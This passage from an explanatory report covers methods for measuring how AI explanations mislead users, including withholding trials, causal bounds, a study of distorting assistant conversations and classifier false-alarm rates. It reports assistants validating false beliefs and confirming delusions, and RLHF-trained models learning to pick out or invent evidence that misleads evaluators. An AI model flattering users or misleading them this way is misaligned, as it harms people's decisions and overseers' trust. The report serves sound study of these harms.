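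Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. They say existing monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and that clinicians notice a decline in performance only after it may have done harm. Their proposals cover models that predict a diagnosis or a risk but not language models, whose written answers are harder to mark as right or wrong.

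*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight. It lists signals that overseers could watch, including unusual output patterns, broken rules, confidence estimates, and disagreement with outside benchmarks. Most of these don't require outcome labels, so they can prompt an early audit. If the skin tool suddenly answers "benign" much more often, the hospital can investigate without waiting a year for missed melanomas to appear.

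In Gaube's air-traffic example, the system logs which recommendations controllers accept or reject, and engineers separately track accuracy and error patterns. Linking the two records case by case would give an over-reliance rate, but the framework doesn't require one. It describes explanations as information that helps overseers find faults in the AI, not as a possible source of error to monitor.

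None of these monitors measures the effect of the explanation. AI Consult shows its colour, rationale and suggested action together, and shadow mode hides all three, so comparing the two groups of clinicians measures only the combined effect of the three. To isolate the effect of the rationale, Penda would need a trial that withholds only the rationale.

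## Separating the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer

A withholding trial measures how many more errors users make when they see explanations with the AI's answers than when they see the answers alone. It doesn't count misled decisions, and the difference can be small even if explanations mislead many people.

### Four kinds of case

When the AI gives a wrong answer, there are four possible cases, because the user's decision could be right or wrong with the explanation and right or wrong without it.

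| | Right with the explanation | Wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | Right both ways | Misled |
| **Wrong without it** | Rescued | Wrong both ways |

Nobody can see which kind a particular case is, because the user makes the decision only once. A trial gives only the error rate in each group. Users who see explanations go wrong in the misled cases and the cases that are wrong both ways. Users who don't see them go wrong in the rescued cases and the cases that are wrong both ways. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of cases, apart from chance, so the cases that are wrong both ways cancel out:

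$$\text{error rate with explanations} - \text{error rate without} = \text{misled} - \text{rescued}$$

In the earlier invented example, users accepted 50% of the AI's wrong answers with explanations and 40% without. For every 100 wrong answers, explanations therefore misled users in 10 more cases than they rescued them. That could mean 10 misled and none rescued, or 40 misled and 30 rescued.

| Per 100 wrong AI answers | No rescues | Some rescues | Most rescues possible |
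|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong both ways | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Misled | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Rescued | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| **Errors with explanations** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Errors without explanations** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If there are no rescues, removing the explanations prevents 10 errors and causes none. If there are as many rescues as possible, removing them prevents 50 errors but causes 40 new ones, and a developer would do much better to find out which explanations help.

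*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) also argues that a change with no average effect isn't necessarily harmless. If half of a website's visitors click a button under the old design and half click it under the new one, the new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the visitors start clicking and the other half stop. Similarly, heat maps in the mole experiment hardly changed how often lay people agreed with wrong answers, but they could still have misled some people while helping about as many others reject wrong answers.

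### How many errors the explanation caused

The trial does limit how many errors the explanation can have caused. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an event would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the share of errors made with explanations that users would not have made without them. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest possible bounds on it. If *e*<sub>1</sub> is the error rate with explanations and *e*<sub>0</sub> the rate without, then in a randomised trial

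$$\frac{\max(0,\; e_1 - e_0)}{e_1} \;\le\; \text{share caused} \;\le\; \frac{\min(e_1,\; 1 - e_0)}{e_1}$$

In the equation above, misled cases equal the difference in error rates plus the rescued cases. Rescued cases can't be fewer than zero, so the lower bound is the difference in error rates. In the example, at least 10 of the 50 errors (20%) are misled decisions. For the upper bound, misled cases can't outnumber the errors made with explanations (50) or the cases that users get right without them (60), so the explanation may have caused all 50 errors.

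The upper bound is lower when users would usually be wrong anyway. If the error rates were 80% with the explanation and 70% without it, users would be right in only 30 cases in 100 without the explanation. The explanation could then have caused at most 30 of the 80 errors, or 37.5%.

The lower bound exceeds 50% only if the explanation more than doubles the error rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility for harmful exposures. They consider it conservative because the true share can be well above the lower bound.

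Explanations that help on average can still mislead people in some cases. On Cohen's logic questions, people missed 58 of 80 wrong answers without explanations and 42 of 80 with language-model explanations. If the two groups were comparable, the explanations prevented at least 16 errors. Under the same assumption, they could also have misled people in up to 22 of the 42 remaining errors, because people caught 22 wrong answers without explanations.

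These bounds are calculated as if the error rates were exact. With 200 wrong answers in each condition, the 10-point difference in the invented example has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. The minimum share could therefore be close to zero instead of 20%.

### Testing whether explanations ever rescue anyone

If explanations never prevent errors, the lower bound is exact, and the explanation caused 20% of the errors. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but not for explanations in general. For example, the routes drawn on the large mazes must have prevented some errors.

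A hospital can test the assumption on its own tool by dividing the cases into groups. Suppose dermatologists and general practitioners each handle half of the wrong AI answers.

| | Errors without explanations | Errors with explanations | Misled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 30% | 20% | 0–20% |
| General practitioners | 50% | 80% | 30–50% |
| All | 40% | 50% | 15–35% |

The overall error rates are the same as before, but the dermatologists did better with explanations. At least 10% of their cases must therefore be rescues, so the assumption is false. Kallus shows that averaging the bounds over such groups gives the tightest bounds the data allow. In this example, averaging narrows the share of errors caused by the explanation from 20–100% to 30–70%, or between 15 and 35 of every 50 errors. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, also uses facts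 about each case to narrow the bounds.

The hospital should choose the groups before it looks at the results. If it tries twenty ways of dividing its doctors, it will probably find a group that, by chance, did better with explanations. Even if every group does worse with explanations, they may still have helped some doctors.

If doctors can choose whether to open the explanation, records of ordinary use can also test the assumption that explanations never prevent errors. Suppose a trial has found error rates of 50% with the explanation and 40% without it. Under the assumption, doctors who open an explanation do no better than they would have done without it, so the error rate in ordinary use can't be below 40%. It can't be above 50% either, because leaving an explanation closed never causes an error. If the rate is 35%, either explanations prevent some errors or the trial's doctors and cases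 weren't typical. Tian and Pearl describe this as a necessary test, so a rate of 46% would be consistent with the assumption but wouldn't prove it.

The same records can narrow the bounds. Suppose that for every 100 wrong answers in ordinary use, doctors open the explanation in 60 cases and make 36 errors, and leave it closed in 40 cases and make 10 errors. Based on the trial, we would expect 40 errors if nobody saw an explanation. Doctors make 46, so the explanations caused at least 6 of the 36 errors made after opening them. We would also expect 60 right decisions without explanations. Those include the 30 cases where doctors left the explanation closed and decided correctly, so at most 30 can be cases where they opened it. The explanations therefore caused between 6 and 30 of the 36 errors, or 17% to 83%. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (2022) studies how much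 such records can be expected to narrow bounds of this kind.

### Designs for the comparison

An experiment can separate the two effects by giving one group no AI, a second group only the AI's answer, and a third group the answer with its explanation. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the answer, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. The mole experiment needed its answer-only version to show that most of the harm came from the answers.

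Both AI groups have to see the same answers, which they didn't in the radiology trial. The simplest fix is to run the model once per case, save the answer and explanation, and hide the explanation from one group. Any difference between the groups may still not be due to the explanation's content, because reading takes time and the presence of text or colour may make an answer look more authoritative. Adding a group that sees a meaningless explanation, such as a heat map with random highlights, can help separate these effects from the effect of the content.

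A hospital can also withhold explanations at random in live use. Withholding them case by case is convenient because each doctor's decisions with explanations can be compared with her own decisions without them. But reading many explanations may change how a doctor treats later answers that come without one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows how this kind of carryover biases trials of AI advice, and the same reasoning applies to explanations.

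One of their models describes growing automation bias. In an invented example, an explanation raises a doctor's acceptance of wrong answers by 4 percentage points the first time she sees one, and by another 12 points once she is used to seeing one every time. If the hospital always shows explanations, the effect eventually reaches 16 points. If a trial hides a random half of them, she gets only half as used to them, so the trial finds an effect of about 4 + 6 = 10 points, and running it longer doesn't correct the underestimate.

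Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with changes from repeated exposure. They propose a design in which some people always have the AI's help, some never do, some start partway through and others stop partway through. Applied to explanations, it allows these comparisons at any point in the trial:

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | Doctors who have always seen explanations and doctors who never have |
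| Immediate | Doctors seeing their first explanation and doctors who never have |
| Habituation | Doctors who have always seen explanations and doctors seeing their first |
| Skilling | Doctors who have just lost explanations and doctors who never had them |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. One can improve decisions while the other worsens them, for example if explanations help doctors catch errors at first but doctors gradually stop checking the explanations. The skilling effect would show whether doctors who are used to explanations are worse at judging answers without them than doctors who never had explanations.

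This design needs many doctors because it divides them into many groups. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that trials with few participants may do better with only the "always" and "never" groups. Both designs assume that one doctor's decisions don't depend on what her colleagues see, which may be false in a clinic where doctors discuss their cases. The proposal also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, so a supplier that updates its model every few months could spoil the trial.

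The easiest design compares the months before and after a hospital adds explanations, but it is also the weakest because other things change in the meantime. Wang and Baiocchi mention growing experience, changes in the patients and shortages that force doctors to make different decisions. The supplier may also release a new model on the same day as the explanations. If over-reliance rises from 40% to 50%, the hospital can't tell whether the explanations or another change was responsible. Adding explanations at different clinics in a random order would help, because the hospital could see how over-reliance changed at clinics that didn't have them yet.

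A hospital could also show the doctor the answer, ask for her decision, then reveal the explanation and let her change her mind. It could then count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, which a withholding trial can't do. But after committing to a decision, the doctor may be less open to the explanation, or may hardly read it if it supports her choice. The counts could therefore underestimate how often the explanation changes decisions when a tool shows it together with the answer.

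### A trial with judges

One trial of random withholding took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge had to decide whether to release each arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used age and criminal history to score the person's risks of missing a court date, being arrested for a new crime and being arrested for a violent one. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases.

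*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Without the PSA, the judge's decisions matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases, and providing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. The recommendation therefore influenced some decisions, and the researchers wanted to know whether it improved them.

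The researchers could see outcomes only after some decisions. If the judge released someone on a signature bond, the records later showed whether that person was arrested again. When the judge demanded cash bail instead, nobody could know how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers could therefore count the people whom the judge wrongly released, but not those from whom the judge demanded cash bail unnecessarily.

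Randomisation solves part of this problem, as invented figures for 1,000 people in each group show.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released and arrested again | 150 | 145 |
| Released and not arrested again | 600 | 615 |
| Cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 250 | 240 |

Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that number, but for every 1,000 cases, the judge released 15 more of these people with the PSA, so 15 fewer faced unnecessary cash bail. Wrong releases also fell by 5, for a total of 20 fewer errors. We can therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

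In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from the PSA. They also estimated that following its recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. They present the results as an illustration of the method because the trial's final data weren't yet available. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

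An average effect near zero could again hide decisions that the PSA made worse and others that it improved. The trial also withheld the whole PSA, including the scores and the recommendation, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the advice. And the method assumes that a judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether she saw the PSA in earlier ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, which avoids problems with repeat defendants. But a judge can still learn from the PSA over hundreds of hearings, which is the bias that concerns Wang and Baiocchi. Imai and colleagues had earlier tested for such carry-over and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect it.

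The method could work for a skin tool that hides its explanations at random. Suppose the tool answers "benign" 8,000 times with explanations and 8,000 times without, and each set includes about 100 melanomas. If doctors' biopsies find 60 melanomas without explanations and 50 with them, the explanations led doctors to miss about 10 more. The hospital can make this comparison without tracing the patients whom doctors sent home. However, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20, so the hospital would need several times as many cases. It would also need random audits to estimate the total number of missed melanomas and calculate what share of the misses the explanations caused.

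### Whether the explanation or the user was at fault

If explanations don't improve decisions, they may have contained nothing useful, or users may have failed to use what they contained. The remedy is a better explanation in the first case and perhaps training in the second. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. The method compares real users with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the available information, as does the measure of reliance loss described earlier.

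The table shows the main quantities, with invented scores for the number of right decisions out of 100.

| Quantity | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal user who sees the case, and one who knows only how common each diagnosis is | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal user who sees the case, and one who sees only what real users decided without the explanation | 90 − 75 = 15 |
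| The explanation's own contribution | Ideal user who sees those decisions and the explanation, and one who sees only the decisions | 78 − 75 = 3 |
| Behavioural value | Real users with the explanation, and real users without it | 72 − 73 = −1 |

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is close to zero, looking closely at individual cases hardly improves decisions, so no explanation can help much. The human-complementary value is what users could still gain from the case. In the example, that is 15 right decisions, but the explanation contains only enough information for 3 of them, so the main problem is the explanation. If it had contained enough for 13 and users still did no better, the problem would more likely be how they used it.

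An explanation that makes a small contribution isn't necessarily useless. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that an explanation with little information of its own can still help people make better use of the information in a case. For instance, a statement that the model is often unreliable contains no information about a particular mole, but it might make a doctor look at the mole more carefully.

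They applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Showing them heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar examples raised it by 8. Without explanations, people had used little of the information in the reviews, and both kinds of explanation contained much of what they had missed.

Random heat maps, however, raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so at least some of the benefit of real heat maps may have come from something else. Perhaps people read the reviews more carefully, or perhaps any highlighting made them more willing to follow the AI. Following the AI more often would raise their accuracy if it was better at the task than they were, but they would also accept more of its errors. The plausible range is 7 to 13 points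 for real heat maps and 3 to 10 points for random ones, so the two estimates overlap.

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 points and +1 point. The reanalysis found that almost all of them added very little to what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by first testing people without explanations. They also cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The review found no significant improvement from explanations.

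This is a useful check before a company spends money on an explanation feature, but it doesn't count misled decisions. The behavioural value can be zero when explanations help users if the AI is right and harm them equally if it is wrong. Researchers can't solve this by applying the framework only to the wrong answers. In a task with two options, an ideal user who knew that every answer was wrong would reject them all and score 100. Real users don't know this, so the comparison would wrongly treat their lack of information as a failure to use it.

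### When a hospital can't withhold explanations

A trial that withholds explanations is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether they do more good than harm. For many tools, the experiments described so far don't settle this. But some explanations contain information that a doctor needs to treat a patient safely, such as a note that the tool had no record of the patient's allergies. A hospital shouldn't hide such warnings to measure their effect. It could keep them all visible and withhold only the model's reasons for its answer.

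The legal limits on hiding an explanation depend on who is entitled to it. If the law gives a patient or a loan applicant the right to reasons for a decision, the organisation may be able to hide the AI's explanation from the person deciding and still provide reasons afterwards. Hiding it is harder to justify when software relies on the US exemption for clinical decision support, because hiding the basis for a recommendation could undermine the claim to that exemption. The hospital would need legal advice before the trial. Showing the explanation after the doctor's first decision may be easier to justify, since she still sees it before she acts.

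If every user must have an explanation from the start, the hospital can randomly assign one of two versions, such as a short rationale and one that includes counter-arguments. This shows which version leads users to accept fewer wrong answers, but not whether either is better than no explanation. The hospital could also test doctors on old cases with and without explanations, which puts no patient at risk.

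The hospital can make some comparisons without assigning anything at random. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describes studies of algorithms that used gradual introductions, cut-off scores and cases that courts assign to judges almost at random. If a tool shows explanations only when the model's confidence is below 90%, for example, the hospital could compare cases at 89% and 91%, which should otherwise be similar. The result would apply only to cases near the cut-off, and few of the AI's errors may fall there. If a rota assigns patients to doctors, the hospital could compare doctors who usually open explanations with doctors who rarely do. But doctors who read explanations may also be more careful in other ways, and assigning patients by rota doesn't remove that difference.

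Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the records how much harm the explanations did. Tian and Pearl show that if all the data come from ordinary use, and the cases with explanations may differ in other ways from those without, the share of errors that the explanation caused could be anything from 0% to 100%. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow that range, and neither does assuming that explanations never prevent errors.

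## Finding misled users in conversation logs

A company that runs a general assistant rarely finds out what happened after a user read an answer, whereas a hospital can eventually learn from a biopsy that an answer was wrong. If a user asks whether a lump sounds worrying or whether her boss is trying to push her out, the company usually has only the conversation to examine. Her later messages may show that she believed a claim or acted on it, but the conversation usually doesn't show what she thought beforehand or whether the claim was true.

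In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. OpenAI's monitors instead flag replies that misreport the model's own reasoning or actions, whatever the effect on the user.

### How the search worked

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were plainly technical or factual, or in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions.

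To protect privacy, the researchers analysed these conversations with a tool called Clio instead of reading them. In Clio, a language model describes each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The researchers saw counts, summaries, and phrases that illustrated what users wrote without quoting them exactly.

For beliefs, a conversation is rated "none" if the AI gives accurate information and admits uncertainty, "mild" if it lets minor errors pass, "moderate" if it validates questionable beliefs, and "severe" if it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information. The threshold for "severe" is high enough that the severe rate alone would leave out cases that could kill someone. One of the invented examples that guided the ratings counts as moderate, although the AI repeatedly supports a person with stage 3 cancer who decides to replace chemotherapy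 with coffee enemas and vitamin C.

The scale for actions mainly measures how much control the user hands over to the AI, from getting help with a decision she still controls to handing over many decisions across her life. It doesn't measure whether the advice was good, so someone who let the AI run her affairs could get a "severe" rating even if all its advice was sound.

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to a user. If a conversation was rated moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. For beliefs, the user had to report acting on a false belief or express firm conviction, as in "I'm convinced now", rather than polite agreement like "that makes sense". For actions, the user had to report doing something because of the AI and regret it.

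| | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates of moderate and severe potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives a rate of 0.076%, or 1 in 1,316, for severe distortion of beliefs. Its text gives only a range for actions, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is consistent with the summary's 1 in 6,000. In the sample, these rates equal about 1,140 conversations for beliefs and 250 for actions. Signs of distorted actions can be more common than severe potential because Opus 4.5 also looked for them in moderate conversations.

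### How accurate the ratings are

To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating in 74.3% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96.3%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

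The conversations in this test came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Anthropic also used conversations that users had opted to share to check its model's labels against human ones in another study of how people use Claude. This respects users' privacy, but people who send feedback may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also deliberately oversampled severe cases, since 50 random conversations would probably have contained none.

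The test therefore can't show how many of the 1,140 "severe" ratings for beliefs were right. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to just 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 1,100 of the ratings would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out a 1% error rate. Many of those mistakes might be moderate cases, which are still worth finding, but the 1 in 1,300 figure could be far too high.

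Other errors make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 conversations from the feedback data, the first filter removed 11.7% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

The evidence for the last column of the table is even weaker. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on a handful of positive examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. But the 1 in 2,100 rate for beliefs represents only about 720 conversations, out of at least 13,000 that the model checked for signs. If it wrongly found signs in 1 in 20 of those it checked, that would account for nearly all of the 720. Sharma and colleagues call these rates a likely lower bound because many users never return to report what happened, but this holds only if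 the model missed more cases than it wrongly counted. They do warn against treating any of their figures as precise.

### Why these aren't rates of misleading explanations

The study measures the possible influence of whole conversations, some longer than a hundred exchanges, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI's explanations. A user who came to believe that her family was spying on her may have been swayed by the AI's reasons, by a bare "CONFIRMED", or by hearing the same thing forty times. She may also have been certain before she started. The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already suspected, and the researchers had no comparison group that saw the same answers without reasons.

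The rules also leave out many of the errors that matter most for explanations. Wrong calculations and faulty code don't count as distortion, so a user who accepted a wrong perimeter because the working looked right wouldn't appear in the results. The first filter also counts a user's correction of the AI as a sign of healthy use and a reason to exclude the conversation. That makes sense when searching for harm, but calculating an over-reliance rate requires both the errors users caught and the errors they accepted.

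Even for beliefs, Opus 4.5 often can't determine what is true from the conversation. For example, a user may suspect that her husband is poisoning her and the AI may agree, but the conversation contains no toxicology report to show whether she is right. Opus 4.5 can assess only whether the AI was more certain than the evidence allowed, and an overconfident guess may turn out to be right.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and Claude models did the filtering, rating and summarising. Opus 4.5 wrote the replies in about one in eight of the conversations, and it might rate reasoning like its own leniently. The researchers published their instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants. Outsiders still can't check the analysis of Claude's conversations, because those are private.

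### Why user ratings are a poor alarm

Ratings are easy to collect, and many assistants already collect them. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher rate of positive ratings than that on all three scales. A monitor that flagged negative ratings would therefore have been less likely to flag them than ordinary conversations.

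Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. But the model counted those actions only if the user regretted them, so low ratings are expected and don't show that people rate a conversation badly whenever they act on bad advice. Ratings stayed above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, which the model counted even without regret. As at Penda Health, users who still believe a false claim have no reason to give a thumbs down.

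The paper also reports low ratings after users had adopted distorted value judgements. This result deserves little weight, because the researchers couldn't find any clear positive examples to test the classifier that detects these cases.

The trend in ratings would also have misled a team that watched nothing else. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and so did the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The models may have improved at most tasks, and Sharma and colleagues can't say why the potential for distortion rose. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

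Approval can do more damage when developers train a model on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for replies that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they will approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this makes errors harder to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which.

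On the passage task, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After the model was trained, evaluators approved of its output more often, although its answers were hardly more accurate. Their over-reliance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task it rose by 18.3 percentage points, even though evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code.

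The passage result bears directly on explanations. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times. Apart from chance and differences between evaluators, the extra acceptances must therefore have come from the new arguments. The trained model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it.

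Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But Wen's figures can't be used to estimate how much ordinary training increases over-reliance.

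Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into replies that could distort a user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a model trained on preferences to select among them. Selecting the preferred replies didn't change the share of distorting ones much, so at least on those prompts, the preference model neither strongly rewarded distortion nor discouraged it.

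### Corrections, complaints, regret and requests for sources

What users write can be more informative than a thumbs up, but its meaning depends on when they write it. If a user immediately replies "no, the border is smooth", she thinks she has caught an error. If she writes the next day that she used the AI's formula and her accounts don't balance, she had probably accepted the answer at first. A monitor that counts both as corrections would mix errors that users caught with errors that misled them. Fewer corrections could mean that the assistant makes fewer mistakes or that its explanations make them harder to notice.

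The complaint about the accounts is especially useful because it contains evidence of both acceptance and a bad outcome. But a user may complain in a new conversation, or to a friend. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed any complaint that only made sense alongside an earlier conversation. Linking users' conversations would reveal more of these cases but somewhat reduce their privacy.

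A user's regret is stronger evidence of the AI's influence if she connects it to the AI's advice herself. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers' rules require such a link, because people also tell assistants about mistakes they made on their own. Even with that link, regret doesn't prove the advice was bad, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Searching for regret also misses users who never discover the error. Most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

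A user who asks for sources may doubt the answer, or may believe it and need a reference for a report. The request is therefore most useful when read together with what she does next. If she gets a reputable-looking link and immediately thanks the assistant, her request doesn't prove that she checked anything. Similarly, under the study's rules, asking "are you sure?" and then accepting ever more confident claims doesn't count as effective pushback.

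None of these signals shows that the explanation caused the wrong decision. The best clue is a user repeating the AI's reason, as in "since you said the mole is symmetrical, I've cancelled my appointment". This user evidently read the explanation, but the answer alone might have persuaded her, as it might have persuaded Anna's doctor.

### Why rare cases produce mostly false alarms

Misleading conversations are rare, so even a classifier that combined all these signals could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 1,000,000 conversations misled the user, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 900 misleading conversations and 19,980 others, so only about 4% of the flagged conversations would be misleading.

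| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the user | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Did not | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 98% of all conversations, but only 900 of its 20,880 flags are correct, or about 1 in 23. In general, if a share *p* of conversations misled the user, the classifier catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

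$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, both would flag about 810 real cases and 400 false alarms, so two-thirds of the shared flags would be correct. But two language models are likely to misclassify the same conversations, such as role-play that reads like a real delusion. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 10,000 would remain, and only about 1 flag in 13 would be correct. Someone would still have to review a flagged conversation before treating the user as misled.

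The company could also correct the overall rate without identifying individual cases, by subtracting the expected false alarms:

$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

With 2.088% of conversations flagged, this gives the correct rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the company believes *f* is 1.9% when it is really 2%, its estimate more than doubles, to about 2.1 in 1,000. Checking for missed cases is even harder. Only 100 of the 979,120 unflagged conversations misled the user, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 of them to expect to find one.

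A noisy classifier may do better at comparing two groups of users, since its false alarms should largely cancel out. Suppose the company randomly gives one group short explanations and another group long ones, with a million conversations in each. If long explanations raise the number of misled users from 1,000 to 1,500, the number of flags rises from 20,880 to 21,320. Chance alone would rarely produce even this 2% increase. The comparison fails, however, if the longer text itself causes more false alarms. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.05% would add about 500 flags, slightly more than the 440 added by the extra misled users.

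## Reviewing and reporting single cases

A trial can show that explanations made a group of doctors miss more melanomas, but when one patient's melanoma has gone untreated for a year, reviewers can only judge how likely it is that the explanation contributed to her doctor's decision. Reviewers get their cases from complaints, random audits and classifiers that search conversation logs.

### Steps in a review

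Anna's doctor first rated the mole "suspicious", but sent her home 14 seconds after the tool displayed "benign" and a sentence about the mole's symmetry and colour. Reviewers should start from the saved screen rather than the doctor's memory, because the doctor now knows the diagnosis and may remember having more doubt than she did, or seeing a more persuasive explanation than the tool gave.

The reviewer next establishes what Anna's doctor could have known at the time. People tend to find an outcome more predictable once they know it (hindsight bias), so a reviewer who has read the biopsy result may think anyone would have seen the melanoma in the photograph. The hospital can reduce this bias by mixing the photograph with others of moles that proved harmless and asking ten dermatologists to judge them without knowing the results. If eight call Anna's mole suspicious, her doctor had a fair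 chance of catching the error. If only two do, many doctors would have sent her home even without AI.

Reviewers then compare the decision with the explanation's claims. If the doctor's notes read "symmetrical, one colour, no follow-up needed", her reasons match the tool's, though she may have seen both features herself. If she wrote that the mole hadn't changed in ten years, she relied on something the explanation didn't mention. Reviewers also look for other causes, such as a full waiting room, a colleague's opinion or a patient who didn't want a biopsy. Finding one doesn't rule out the explanation as a cause, since a tired doctor may be more likely to accept a plausible reason.

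The best available test is to replay the case with other doctors. The comparison should include only those who first call the mole suspicious, as Anna's doctor did. Suppose 40 doctors do. Twenty of them then see only "benign", and 8 send the patient home. The other 20 also see the sentence about symmetry, and 14 send her home. Taken at face value, these results mean that the explanation caused at least 6 of the 14 errors, by the bounds described earlier. But the difference of 30 percentage points between the groups has a margin of error of about 29 points.

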